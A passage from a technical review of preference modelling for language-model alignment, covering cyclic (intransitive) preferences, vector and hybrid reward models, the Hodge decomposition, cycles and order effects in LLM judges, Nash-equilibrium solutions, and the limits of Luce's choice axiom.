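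The ablations give little reason to credit the improvement to cycles. Two coordinates can represent a cycle of three, but the two-coordinate version was only 2.29 points better than GRPO with Bradley–Terry. The big gains came from adding the second and third pairs of coordinates. These extra coordinates can represent preferences that two can't, such as a cycle of good answers that all beat a bad one, so the ablations don't completely rule out a role for cycles. However, the extra coordinates also give the rescaling and the controller more separate signals to balance.

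Averaging over the group also removes much of the information about cycles. If A, B and C form an even cycle and appear equally often, each averages zero, so the cycle has no effect on training. It affects training only when some of them appear more often than others.

The comparison with earlier methods supports the same conclusion. SPPO and GPO used the same type of vector model, with the same ability to represent cycles, but their length-controlled win rates were 39.45% and 38.98%, both lower than with Bradley–Terry. The new method differed mainly in how training used the coordinates.

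It is also unclear what the separate pairs of coordinates mean. Umer and colleagues describe them as roughly distinguishable qualities, such as factual accuracy against fluency. But they weight every pair equally, so the preferences don't determine the pairs. We can replace two pairs by their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, without changing any vector's length or any predicted preference. This would change the separate advantages, though, so two preference models that agree about every comparison could train a chatbot differently.

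A direct test would replace the vector model with several ordinary reward models, one for each quality, and keep the separate rescaling and the controller. If this version did equally well, the benefit would come from using several scores and would not require a model that allows cycles. Umer and colleagues did not make this comparison or report how often their preference model predicted cycles among the sampled responses.

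One result suggests that a single score for each response can be enough to train a language model well. Starting from a stronger language model, Gemma 2 9B, their method achieved a length-controlled win rate of 74.31%. They cite 72.4% for SimPO, an earlier method that used the same base model and learned from responses labelled by ArmoRM. ArmoRM rates several qualities but combines them into one score, so its preferences can't form cycles.

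## The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model: a ranking plus a cyclic part

The General Preference Model uses the same vectors for rankings and cycles. Huang and colleagues (ICML 2026) separate the two in their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which gives each response an ordinary reward for overall quality and a vector for any cyclic preferences. They compare this to the board game *Stratego*, in which higher-ranking pieces usually beat lower ones, but the marshal beats the miner, the miner defuses the mine and the mine destroys the marshal.

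### Splitting a table of preference scores

The model builds on the combinatorial Hodge decomposition, which splits any table of preference scores into differences between ratings and a remainder. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, applied it to rankings. If people have compared every pair of $n$ options equally often, the calculation is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = s_{ij} - (r_i - r_j)$$

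The rating $r_i$ is option $i$'s average preference score, counting its score against itself as zero. The cyclic part $c_{ij}$ is the part of the preference score that the ratings don't account for. Each row of the cyclic part sums to zero, so an option's positive entries against some rivals cancel its negative entries against others.

Suppose A, B and C form the Condorcet cycle, with a score of 0.69 at each step, and 90% of people prefer a fourth option, D, to each of them:

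| Score of row over column | A | B | C | D | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | −2.20 | −0.55 |
| B | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | −2.20 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | −2.20 | −0.55 |
| D | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 | 1.65 |

D's rating is 2.20 higher than those of A, B and C, which are equal. Subtracting these rating differences from the table leaves the cycle, with 0.69 at each step and zero for every comparison with D.

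For any ratings at all,

$$\sum_{i,j}(r_i - r_j)\,c_{ij} = 2\sum_i r_i \sum_j c_{ij} = 0$$

The sums of squares of the two parts therefore add up to the sum of squares of the whole table, and no other ratings would leave a smaller remainder. In this example, the ratings account for 91% of the total sum of squares and the cycle for 9%.

Preferences can have a large cyclic part without containing a cycle. In the earlier example, A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. The ratings are 0.87, 0 and −0.87, and the remainder is a cycle with 1.33 at each step. This remainder accounts for 54% of the sum of squares, although the preferences have a clear order. The cyclic part measures any departure from a difference of scores, even when a reward model could still predict every winner correctly.

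If people haven't compared some pairs, a third part can appear. Jiang and colleagues give an example of six options in a loop where every fully compared set of three is consistent, but the loop as a whole is not. When every pair has been compared, the cyclic part is always a sum of cycles of three. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such small cycles often occur among options of similar quality. For example, food lovers may not agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all may prefer the second group to the first.

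*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) extended the split from a finite list to any population of players, such as all the neural networks that could play a game. A player's rating is its average score against the population, and the cyclic part averages to zero for every player.

The split therefore depends on how common each response is in the population. If A, B and C are equally common, their cycle has no ranking part. If A makes up half of the population and B and C a quarter each, C's average score is 0.17, A's is 0 and B's is −0.17, so the same cycle produces the ranking C, A, B. Training a language model changes which responses it gives, and so changes the split even if nobody's preferences change.

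### The hybrid formula

Huang and colleagues add a reward $r_i$ to the General Preference Model. With $w_l(x)$ for the gate's weights and $(a_{il}, b_{il})$ for the $l$-th pair of coordinates in response $i$'s vector, the preference score is

$$s_{ij} = C_1\,(r_i - r_j) + C_2 \sum_l w_l(x)\,\big(a_{il}\,b_{jl} - b_{il}\,a_{jl}\big)$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ set the balance between the two parts. The model clips each reward to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ to keep training stable. The unit-length vectors and the training loss are the same as in the General Preference Model.

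The smallest version, which has two coordinates and a reward, cannot match the table above exactly if vectors must have unit length. D's vector would have to lie at the centre of the triangle formed by the vectors of A, B and C, which is inside the circle that unit vectors lie on. The model can still predict every winner correctly. For example, if D has the same vector as A and a reward 2.20 higher than the others (with $C_1 = 1$), the model predicts that D beats A 90% of the time, B 95% and C 82%. With four coordinates and a reward, the model can match the table exactly.

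### Does a vector model need a separate reward?

Huang and colleagues justify the separate reward with a theorem about a dominant response, one that beats every member of a cycle. The theorem correctly states that a vector model needs more than two coordinates to represent both the cycle and the dominant response, as explained in the section on vector models. It also states that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is some cycle that no choice of vectors can represent together with a dominant response.

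The proof doesn't establish this second claim. It spaces the members of a cycle evenly around a circle and then copies the same two coordinates into every other pair. A dominant response then faces the same obstacle as with two coordinates, because the copies add nothing new. But this rules out only one way of representing the cycle. We can instead put the cycle in the first pair of coordinates, scaled up to keep the same scores, and use another pair for the dominant response:

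| Response | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the cycle at angle $\theta$ | $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Dominant response | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |

The dominant response scores 1 against every member, and the second pair has no effect on comparisons within the cycle. The first half of the proof uses essentially this construction, so four coordinates are enough for the same cycle that the second half presents as impossible. The construction works for a cycle of any length, and it also works with unit-length vectors if we shrink the cycle members' coordinates and adjust the gate's weights to compensate.

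More generally, adding a dominant response never requires more than two extra coordinates. A vector model can still have too few coordinates if the results among the other responses are complicated. For example, four coordinates can't represent Rajkumar and colleagues' balanced tournament of 11 options plus one that beats all 11. The hybrid with two coordinates and a reward can't represent it either. That hybrid is a special case of the four-coordinate model, because its reward is equivalent to two more coordinates, $(r_i, 1)$.

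Huang and colleagues also argue that a high enough reward can always make a dominant response beat every response in the cycle, because the cyclic score is bounded. Clipping limits the difference between two responses' rewards to at most $2\delta$, so this is guaranteed only if $2\delta C_1$ is larger than the maximum cyclic score.

The separate reward could still make learning easier, because a vector model has to learn to use one pair of coordinates as a ranking, while the hybrid has a ranking built in.

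### A dominant response and a cycle

Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial cycles that they built from UltraFeedback as Zhang and colleagues did. They gave each cycle of three a fourth response that had better ratings than the others on all the chosen criteria.

Both types of model learned in two stages. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to about 75%, as the models learned to recognise the dominant response. That response appears in three of the six pairs, so a model that gets those right and is at chance on the other three averages 75%. Accuracy then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle.

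The hybrid finished the first stage faster than a four-coordinate vector model and ended with higher accuracy, while a two-coordinate vector model failed to learn the cycle. Huang and colleagues describe these differences but don't give each model's final accuracy. The most useful comparison is between the smallest hybrid and the four-coordinate model. The vector model can represent everything the hybrid can, so any advantage for the hybrid must come from learning. The test did not include Bradley–Terry, which could get at most five of the six pairs right (83%).

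### Results on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 asks a preference model to pick the best of four responses. It has six categories: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "Ties", which tests whether a model can separate correct answers from incorrect ones when several are correct. Huang and colleagues trained all their models on the same 80,000 or so comparisons and report these average accuracies:

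| Model | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| Vector, 2 coordinates | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| Vector, 4 coordinates | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, 2 coordinates and a reward | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, 4 coordinates and a reward | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The best hybrid leads the best alternative by 1.23 percentage points on the smaller base model and 0.85 on the larger one. Huang and colleagues report one result per model, with no repeated training runs or margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether these leads would hold with a different random seed.

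They highlight the hybrid's results on Ties as evidence that it handles complex preferences well, but Ties has only 102 questions. On the larger base, the hybrid scored 74.51% and Bradley–Terry 73.53%, a difference of one question. On the smaller base, the difference was two questions. Differences were larger in other categories, but they did not always favor the hybrid. With two coordinates and a reward, the larger hybrid scored 3.8 points higher than Bradley–Terry on both factuality and staying on topic, but 4.4 points lower on mathematics.

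The researchers also removed one feature of the hybrid at a time. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points:

| Hybrid | No gate | No clipping | No unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 2 coordinates | −1.14 | −0.52 | −0.79 |
| 2B, 4 coordinates | −0.36 | +0.12 | −0.34 |
| 8B, 2 coordinates | −0.40 | −0.34 | −0.97 |
| 8B, 4 coordinates | +0.37 | −0.19 | +0.58 |

All three features seem to help when there are two coordinates, but the results are mixed with four. The best score on the larger base, 71.25%, came from a hybrid without unit-length vectors. These differences in score are about as large as the hybrid's lead over the other models, so much of that lead could be due to small design choices or chance.

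The same paper helps explain why Zhang and colleagues' best vector model led Bradley–Terry by 7.44 points on the original RewardBench with the smaller base model. Huang and colleagues divided every model's scores by 0.1, not just the vector model's. Their Bradley–Terry model reached 79.76%, about five points higher than Zhang and colleagues', and the best vector model's lead shrank to 1.23 points. Other training details may also have differed, but the scale of the scores now seems to explain much of the original gap. The best hybrid reached 82.20% on this test.

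### The two parts overlap

The vector part of the hybrid is purely cyclic only if the responses' vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues expected unit length to help, because vectors spread evenly in all directions average to zero, but nothing in training makes them spread evenly. In the two-coordinate hybrid on the smaller base, they measured an average vector of about (0.13, −0.51), with length 0.53. They acknowledge that the vectors may therefore contain some of the ranking.

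We can work out what this hidden ranking looks like. Write $[v_i, v_j]$ for $a_i b_j - b_i a_j$, and let $m$ be the average vector. Then

$$[v_i, v_j] = \big([v_i, m] - [v_j, m]\big) + [v_i - m,\; v_j - m]$$

The term in large brackets is a difference between two scores, just like a difference between two rewards. The last term averages to zero over the responses, so it is the true cyclic part. With an average vector of length 0.53, the hidden score can range from −0.53 to 0.53 before it is multiplied by the gate's weight.

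A developer could correct this after training by adding the hidden score to each response's reward and subtracting $m$ from its vector, which would separate the parts without changing any prediction. The developer should compute the average separately for each prompt, because responses are compared only with other responses to the same prompt.

The vector part might contain no cycles. *On the Limitations of Elo* includes a proof that two coordinates either rank all the options consistently or place them all in one cycle. If the vectors for a prompt all fall within half of the circle, the vector part is a second ranking. The benchmark results therefore can't show that the hybrid gained accuracy by representing cycles.

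### Training with the ranking first

Huang and colleagues also used the hybrid to train a chatbot, with a method that starts with the ranking and introduces the cyclic part gradually. In round $t$, the preference score is

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\times\text{ranking part} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\times\text{cyclic part}$$

The first round gives the ranking part a weight of 2 and the cyclic part a weight of 0. By the third and last round, the ranking part's weight has only fallen to 1.58, and the cyclic part's has risen to 0.42.

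They compared this with ordinary SPPO, which uses the same preference model in every round. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, starting from 33.13%:

| Preference model and method | 2B preference model | 8B preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.08% | 40.56% |
| Vector, SPPO | 40.25% | 41.14% |
| Hybrid, SPPO | 43.00% | 40.62% |
| Hybrid, ranking first | 44.75% | 41.90% |

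With the larger preference model, the hybrid did no better than Bradley–Terry until the researchers gave the ranking more weight. Reversing the schedule, so that the first round used only the cyclic part, lowered the result from 41.90% to 38.66%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should learn general quality before finer distinctions. A simpler explanation for the successful schedule's results is that the ranking part is more useful throughout, since it has the larger weight in every round. The schedule also makes the preference model more confident, so increasing the size of a Bradley–Terry model's scores in the same way would help to test this explanation.

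### A Bayesian version with uncertainty

Okahara and colleagues use the same decomposition in a Bayesian model from January 2026 that estimates the uncertainty in each part. It applies to a fixed list of options that people have compared repeatedly. The model produces many plausible tables of preference scores instead of one, and the share that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity estimates the probability that the options have a consistent order. This avoids treating a large cyclic part as proof of a cycle.

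The model starts by assuming that most of the cyclic part is close to zero. Its horseshoe prior heavily shrinks weakly supported patterns but leaves strongly supported ones almost unchanged. The hybrid has no equivalent prior. Its gate can reduce the cyclic part for a given prompt, but the training loss doesn't favour this when the evidence for a cycle is weak.

Okahara and colleagues simulated ten options with 20 comparisons per pair. Their model's 95% intervals contained the true preference score 93% of the time, compared with 36% for a Bayesian version of Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry was bound to do badly because the simulated data had a substantial cyclic part. The more useful finding is that their own model's coverage was close to the intended 95%.

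They then analysed 10,693 fights among ten canaries, recorded in 1936 and 1937. The ranking accounted for 57% of the sum of squared scores and the cyclic part for 43%, and every plausible table was intransitive. An extended model that includes facts about each pair helps explain this intransitivity. Males usually dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates. In one cycle, a female dominated her mate, he dominated another male, and that male dominated her. Sex and mating explained 82% of the ranking part but only 34% of the cyclic part.

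The evidence was much weaker for nine guanacos, relatives of the llama. They had 503 recorded interactions, or about 14 per pair, compared with about 238 fights per pair for the canaries. The model gave a 63% probability that the guanacos had a consistent order. It placed the only male at the bottom with high probability, but the finer distinctions among the females depended on the choice of prior.

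Reward-model data are far sparser still. Okahara and colleagues warn that the model's estimates for pairs nobody has compared are extrapolations. The cyclic part also grows from 36 independent numbers for ten options to 4,851 for 100, which slows the calculations. The method is therefore better suited to a few responses that many people have judged than to training a reward model.

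## Models that read both responses together

Reward models, vector models and the hybrid all process each response separately, then combine the results with a fixed formula. A pairwise model instead takes the prompt and both responses as a single input and predicts which response people will prefer.

*LLM-Blender* (2023) describes one such model, PairRanker, which its developers later released as PairRM. It joins the prompt and the two responses into one sequence, so the network can compare the responses in detail. The network then gives each response a score, and the difference between the scores is the preference score. Bradley–Terry also uses the difference between two scores, but in PairRanker a response's score can change with the response it is compared to. PairRanker can therefore score A above B, B above C and C above A.

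Munos and colleagues use a pairwise model in Nash learning from human feedback. They gave a language model a text and two numbered summaries, told it to pick the better one, and converted its output into a probability. They then trained the model on 92,820 human comparisons. Developers can also skip this training and prompt a general-purpose language model to choose. They call a model used this way a judge.

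A pairwise model takes each pair of responses as a separate input, so a flexible enough network can give each pair any probability, regardless of the probabilities it gives other pairs. It can therefore represent any preference matrix, without needing more coordinates as the number of responses grows. But training may still not find the right probabilities. In tests by Munos and colleagues, a pairwise model's accuracy on new summaries peaked at about 78%, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. This gain may not come from representing cycles, because reading two summaries side by side could also make differences easier to detect.

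### Order effects

A pairwise model can change its answer when the two responses swap places, which a vector model can't do. Munos and colleagues assume in their theory that $p_{ij}$ and $p_{ji}$ add up to one, but a prompt with numbered summaries doesn't guarantee this.

Let $g(i,j)$ be the preference score for $i$ over $j$ when $i$ comes first. Suppose the true score is 0.5, so 62% of people prefer $i$, but the model adds 2 to the score of whichever response comes first. It then gives $i$ a 92% chance when $i$ comes first, and gives $j$ an 82% chance when $j$ comes first. Running both orders and combining the scores fixes this:

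$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(g(i,j) - g(j,i)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(2.5 - 1.5\big) = 0.5$$

The result is always skew-symmetric, and it is correct if the advantage of coming first is the same in both orders. Averaging the probabilities for $i$, 92% and 18%, gives 55%, which picks the right winner but understates the preference.

Running each comparison only once, in a random order, takes less compute and balances out the advantage of position over many comparisons. But it can create cycles. If a judge always picks the first response, three responses will form a cycle a quarter of the time, just as with coin tosses. If the developer instead always shows A before B and C, and B before C, the same judge produces a consistent ranking that reflects only the order of presentation.

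### The cost of comparing every pair

Comparing $K$ responses takes $K(K-1)/2$ calls, or $K(K-1)$ with both orders. Sixteen responses therefore take 240 calls with both orders.

AlpacaEval reduces the number of comparisons it needs by comparing every chatbot with the same reference chatbot. This works well only if the judge is consistent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used each of 20 chatbots as the reference in turn, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout.

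"Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge" recommends comparing every pair of chatbots and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. To reduce the number of comparisons, the paper also tests a tournament that matches each new chatbot with opponents close to its estimated strength. A chatbot added to a list of 20 then faces about five opponents instead of all 20, and the rankings matched human votes almost as well. This method depends on the chatbots having at least a rough order.

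### How often judges produce cycles

Xu and colleagues also looked for cycles on individual prompts. They chose four sets of three chatbots and had two judges compare the chatbots' answers. Each judge made every comparison twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. The table gives the share of prompts on which the judge's preferences were non-transitive:

| Gaps between the three chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
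|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps throughout | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Best one clearly ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Top two close, third clearly behind | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles at a rate not far from the 25% that coin tosses would give. On more than 96% of prompts, swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of its three choices. GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles on prompts where the order affected its choices than on prompts where it didn't, but it still produced some on the latter. Averaging over both orders gave 17% to 44% fewer cycles than using a random order. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced order effects but increased cycles, so the two problems are at least partly separate.

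When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the prompts, they found no cycles among the 20 chatbots. One small inconsistency they highlight is that GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus in 72% of comparisons and GPT-4o beat it in 68%.

Ordinary mistakes could explain GPT-4-Turbo's cycles on individual prompts. Suppose three responses have a true order A, B, C, and the judge gets each pair right with probability $q$, independently of the others. A cycle appears if the A–C judgement is the only wrong one or the only right one, which has probability

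$$q^2(1-q) + q(1-q)^2 = q(1-q)$$

A judge that gets 5% of pairs wrong would therefore produce cycles 4.75% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo's figures correspond to error rates of about 4% to 9%.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three other judges on long answers to factual questions. They asked for each judgement three times and took the majority:

| Judge | Rate of cycles | Agreement with human choices |
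|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 68.3% |

Gemini produced three times as many cycles as GPT-4o but agreed with people almost as often. Under the simple error model, the cycle rates correspond to mistakes on about 5%, 14% and 19% of pairs. These error estimates may be too high, because Jahan and colleagues treat some triples as untestable when the first two comparisons already rule out a cycle. Leaving those triples out of the total would raise the cycle rate.

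*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer judges on sets of four responses from RewardBench 2. GPT-5.2 produced a cycle in 5.0% of the sets and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 8.2%. Each set contains four triples, of which at most two can form cycles, so at most 2.5% of GPT-5.2's triples and 4.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's formed cycles. These rates are lower than most of those above, but the responses came from a different dataset, so the comparison doesn't show how much judges have improved.

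A low cycle rate doesn't mean a judge is accurate. With one prompt, Qwen3-32B produced cycles in 2.3% of sets and picked the better response in 76.8% of pairs. With another, it produced cycles in 6.7% of sets but picked the better response in 85.7% of pairs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that cautious prompts lead to more ties, which leave fewer preferences to form cycles.

If there were no ties, random mistakes on about 2.3% of pairs would produce cycles in 6.7% of sets. Yet with that prompt Qwen3-32B was wrong on 14.3% of the pairs it didn't call a tie, so most of its mistakes seem to fit some consistent ranking. For example, a judge that always favours longer answers makes many mistakes without producing any cycles.

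### Consistent within a run, stable between runs

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical way to count cycles of three. When there are no ties, every triple without a cycle has exactly one option that beats the other two. An option with $w_i$ wins has this position in $w_i(w_i-1)/2$ triples, so the number of cycles among $n$ options is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}$$

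For example, if A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all three, the options have 1, 1, 1 and 3 wins. The formula gives $4 - 3 = 1$ cycle.

Pokharel and colleagues asked three small open models to rank homeless households by their need for housing and emergency patients by urgency. They measured how many cycles each model produced and how much its final ranking changed between runs. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it picks a new random ranking for each run and follows it exactly, it produces no cycles, but its rankings are useless. Another model could produce the same cycle in every run.

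Llama 3 8B produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen2.5 7B had the most stable rankings on all four, although it produced the most cycles on three of them.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that the proportion of triples forming cycles stayed about the same as they added more people to a ranking, whereas it fell towards zero in their simulations of a Bradley–Terry judge. This difference comes from how they built the rankings, so it isn't evidence against Bradley–Terry. They created the smaller rankings by picking people at random from the full dataset, and a random subset has the same expected proportion of cycles as the full set, whatever the judge. In the simulations, each new option extended the range of scores, so a growing share of comparisons were easy.

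### Filtering cycles as noise

Some researchers treat judges' cycles as mistakes and remove them. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this before using one judge's choices to train another. The original judge, Qwen2.5-Max, compared pairs of answers from 14 chatbots in both orders, and a disagreement between the orders counted as a tie. The method finds groups of answers linked by cycles, ranks the answers in each group by their number of wins, and discards every judgement that conflicts with the ranking. This leaves about 80% of the data.

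Researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on either the original or the filtered data, then tested it on answers from seven other chatbots. Filtering reduced the average share of answers that were part of cycles from 64.3% to 50.5%. Discarding a random fifth of the data instead had little effect overall.

These percentages are much higher than the earlier ones because they measure the share of answers in a cycle rather than the share of triples that form one. Suppose seven answers have a consistent order except that the last beats the first. All seven are then in a cycle, although only five of the 35 triples form one. Ties can also link answers into these groups.

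The filtered data made the new judge much more consistent, but its average agreement with human choices rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. If cycles were a major cause of its disagreements with people, we would expect a bigger improvement.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues filter out cycles while training a chatbot. For each prompt, a judge compares every pair of sampled responses. They then look for a ranking that conflicts with as few of these judgements as possible, and discard the judgements that conflict with it. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

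The argument for this method assumes that a true ranking exists and that each judgement is independently right with the same probability, above one half. A wrong judgement between responses far apart in the ranking then tends to create many cycles, because it conflicts with correct judgements about the responses in between. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the discarded judgements were wrong, compared with 20% of all judgements. But the simulations start with a true ranking, so they can't show whether cycles in real data are mistakes.

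They then trained Qwen3-14B with different ways of turning judgements into rewards, and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Reward | Score, with standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|
| Win rate, no filtering | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Random removal of judgements in cycles | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Ratings from the Hodge decomposition | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Filtering | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

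Filtering did best, but its lead over the Hodge ratings was smaller than the variation between runs. The Hodge ratings also remove the cyclic part of the preferences, but they use every individual judgement.

If a cycle is real, filtering can create a preference that people don't have. Suppose the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the judge's verdicts match. Each response has one win and one loss, so all three receive the same reward if win rates are unfiltered. The filter has to discard one of the three judgements, with nothing to indicate which. If it discards C over A, the rewards become 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, although the majority prefers C to A. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove valid preferences when responses are good in different ways.

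### Keeping cycles as possible signal

Munos and colleagues argue for preference models that can represent cycles, because a population's preferences may contain Condorcet cycles. This argument is strongest for a model trained on many people's choices. A prompted judge doesn't represent a population in the same way, so its cycles may not match anyone's preferences.

Munos and colleagues trained several summarisers with Nash learning and one with ordinary RLHF, then used PaLM 2, a larger language model, to compare their summaries. The best Nash version beat the RLHF version 59.8% of the time. This doesn't settle which method is better. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two methods learned from different models of human preferences.

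That version also beat each of the other 13 systems in the comparison, so it was a Condorcet winner. But the table contains a cycle. The RLHF version beat a version trained against itself (51.1%), which beat another Nash version (50.1%), which in turn beat the RLHF version (50.1%). All three results are within the margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points.

Repeating a judgement doesn't show whether a cycle is real, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. A better test would be to select cycles that persist across both orders of the responses and several wordings of the prompt, then ask enough people to compare each of the three pairs. If the majority preferences formed the same cycles, filtering them out would remove real information.

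### What to optimise when no response is best

If there is no Condorcet winner, a developer can instead look for a mix of responses that does at least as well as any alternative. If a language model gives response $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the condition is

$$\sum_i \pi_i\, p_{ij} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every response } j$$

Munos and colleagues describe this as a game in which two players each choose a mix of responses, and a player wins if people prefer its response. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that, for any finite preference matrix, there is a mix such that if both players use it, neither can do better by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that voting theorists call the same solution a maximal lottery.

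For the Condorcet cycle, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of giving A, B and C. Against A, the mix wins with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{3}b + \tfrac{2}{3}c = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}(c - b)$$

This is at least one half only if $c \ge b$. The same calculation against B requires $a \ge c$, and the one against C requires $b \ge a$. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the solution is to give each response a third of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* trained a language model on cyclic preferences about three colours, and the model learned to name each colour about 33% of the time.

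If a Condorcet winner exists, the solution is to give that response every time, because any other mix loses to it. In the earlier example where D beats all three members of the cycle, the language model should always give D. A single response can be the solution only if it wins at least half the time against every other response, so if there are no ties, it must be a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues also show that if there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the mix must contain at least three responses. A mix of two would lose to whichever of them the majority prefers.

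In an uneven cycle of three, each response's share of the mix is proportional to how far the preference between the other two is from 50%. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The distances are 40, 10 and 10 percentage points, so C appears two thirds of the time and A and B a sixth each. Yet A has the highest average win rate, at 65%, compared with 50% for C. A's large win over B matters little because B is rare in the mix.

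Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium when training includes the usual penalty for moving far from the language model's original behaviour. This equilibrium usually gives some probability to other responses even when there is a Condorcet winner, because the penalty discourages dropping them completely. A language model that always switches to whatever beats its current response could go round a cycle forever. Nash-MD, the algorithm they propose, instead improves the language model against a blend of its current and original versions. They prove that an idealised form of the algorithm converges to the equilibrium.

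A judge's small mistakes can change the solution a lot, but they have little effect on how often people would prefer an alternative. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 51% prefer A to C. A is the Condorcet winner, so the solution always picks A. If a judge gets the first two probabilities right but puts A over C at 49%, its preferences form a cycle, and the solution becomes a mix of about 48% A, 5% B and 48% C. People would still prefer a response from this mix to A 49% of the time. In general, if each of the judge's probabilities is within two percentage points of the truth, the resulting mix wins at least 48% of the time against any response.

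## Preferences that change with the options on offer

The models described so far predict which of two responses people will prefer. But people often choose from more than two options, and annotators sometimes rank a whole list of responses. The other options can then change how people compare two responses, and no preference matrix can record this effect. The General Preference Model's gate can't capture it either, because its weights change with the prompt and not with the set of responses.

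### Luce's axiom and the two buses

Luce's rule, under which people choose options in proportion to their weights, rests on an axiom that is also called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If $P(x \mid S)$ is the probability that people choose $x$ from the set $S$, then for any two sets $S$ and $T$ that both contain $x$ and $y$,

$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)} = \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(y \mid T)}$$

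With weights of 9, 3 and 1, for example, people choose A three times as often as B, whether or not C is available.

The standard counterexample to Luce's axiom concerns commuters who are evenly split between driving and taking a red bus. The bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom keeps the shares of the car and the red bus equal, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option gets a third and the car loses a third of its users. More plausibly, half of the commuters still drive and a quarter take each bus, which changes the ratio of car to red bus from 1 to 2.

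*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar hypothetical example with soft drinks. Half of the customers want a cola, and nearly all of those prefer Pepsi to Coke. When Coke and 7-Up are the only two drinks, each gets 50% of customers. When Pepsi is added, Coke falls to 1% and 7-Up stays at 50%.

A mixture of rankings can represent both examples. In the bus example, half of the population ranks the car first, the other half ranks it last, and everyone orders the two buses at random. Random utility models can therefore violate Luce's axiom, but they satisfy a weaker condition.

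### Regularity

Regularity means that adding options to a set can't raise the probability that people choose any of the original ones. If every option in $S$ is also in $T$, then

$$P(x \mid S) \ge P(x \mid T) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } S$$

Every random utility model satisfies this. A person chooses $x$ from $T$ only if they rank $x$ above everything else in $T$. They then also rank $x$ above everything else in $S$, so they choose $x$ from $S$ too. Adding up the probabilities of the rankings that lead to each choice gives the inequality.

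Regularity also implies the triangle inequality from the section on mixtures, so people who violate that inequality must also violate regularity when they see all three options, whatever they choose. In a cycle with 70% at each step, for example, every option wins only 30% of the time against one of its rivals. When people choose from all three, some option must be chosen at least a third of the time, which is more than its 30% in that pair.

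### The decoy experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, showed that people can violate regularity in a predictable direction. They asked 153 business students to choose between products described by two attributes. One of their examples is beer:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
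| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

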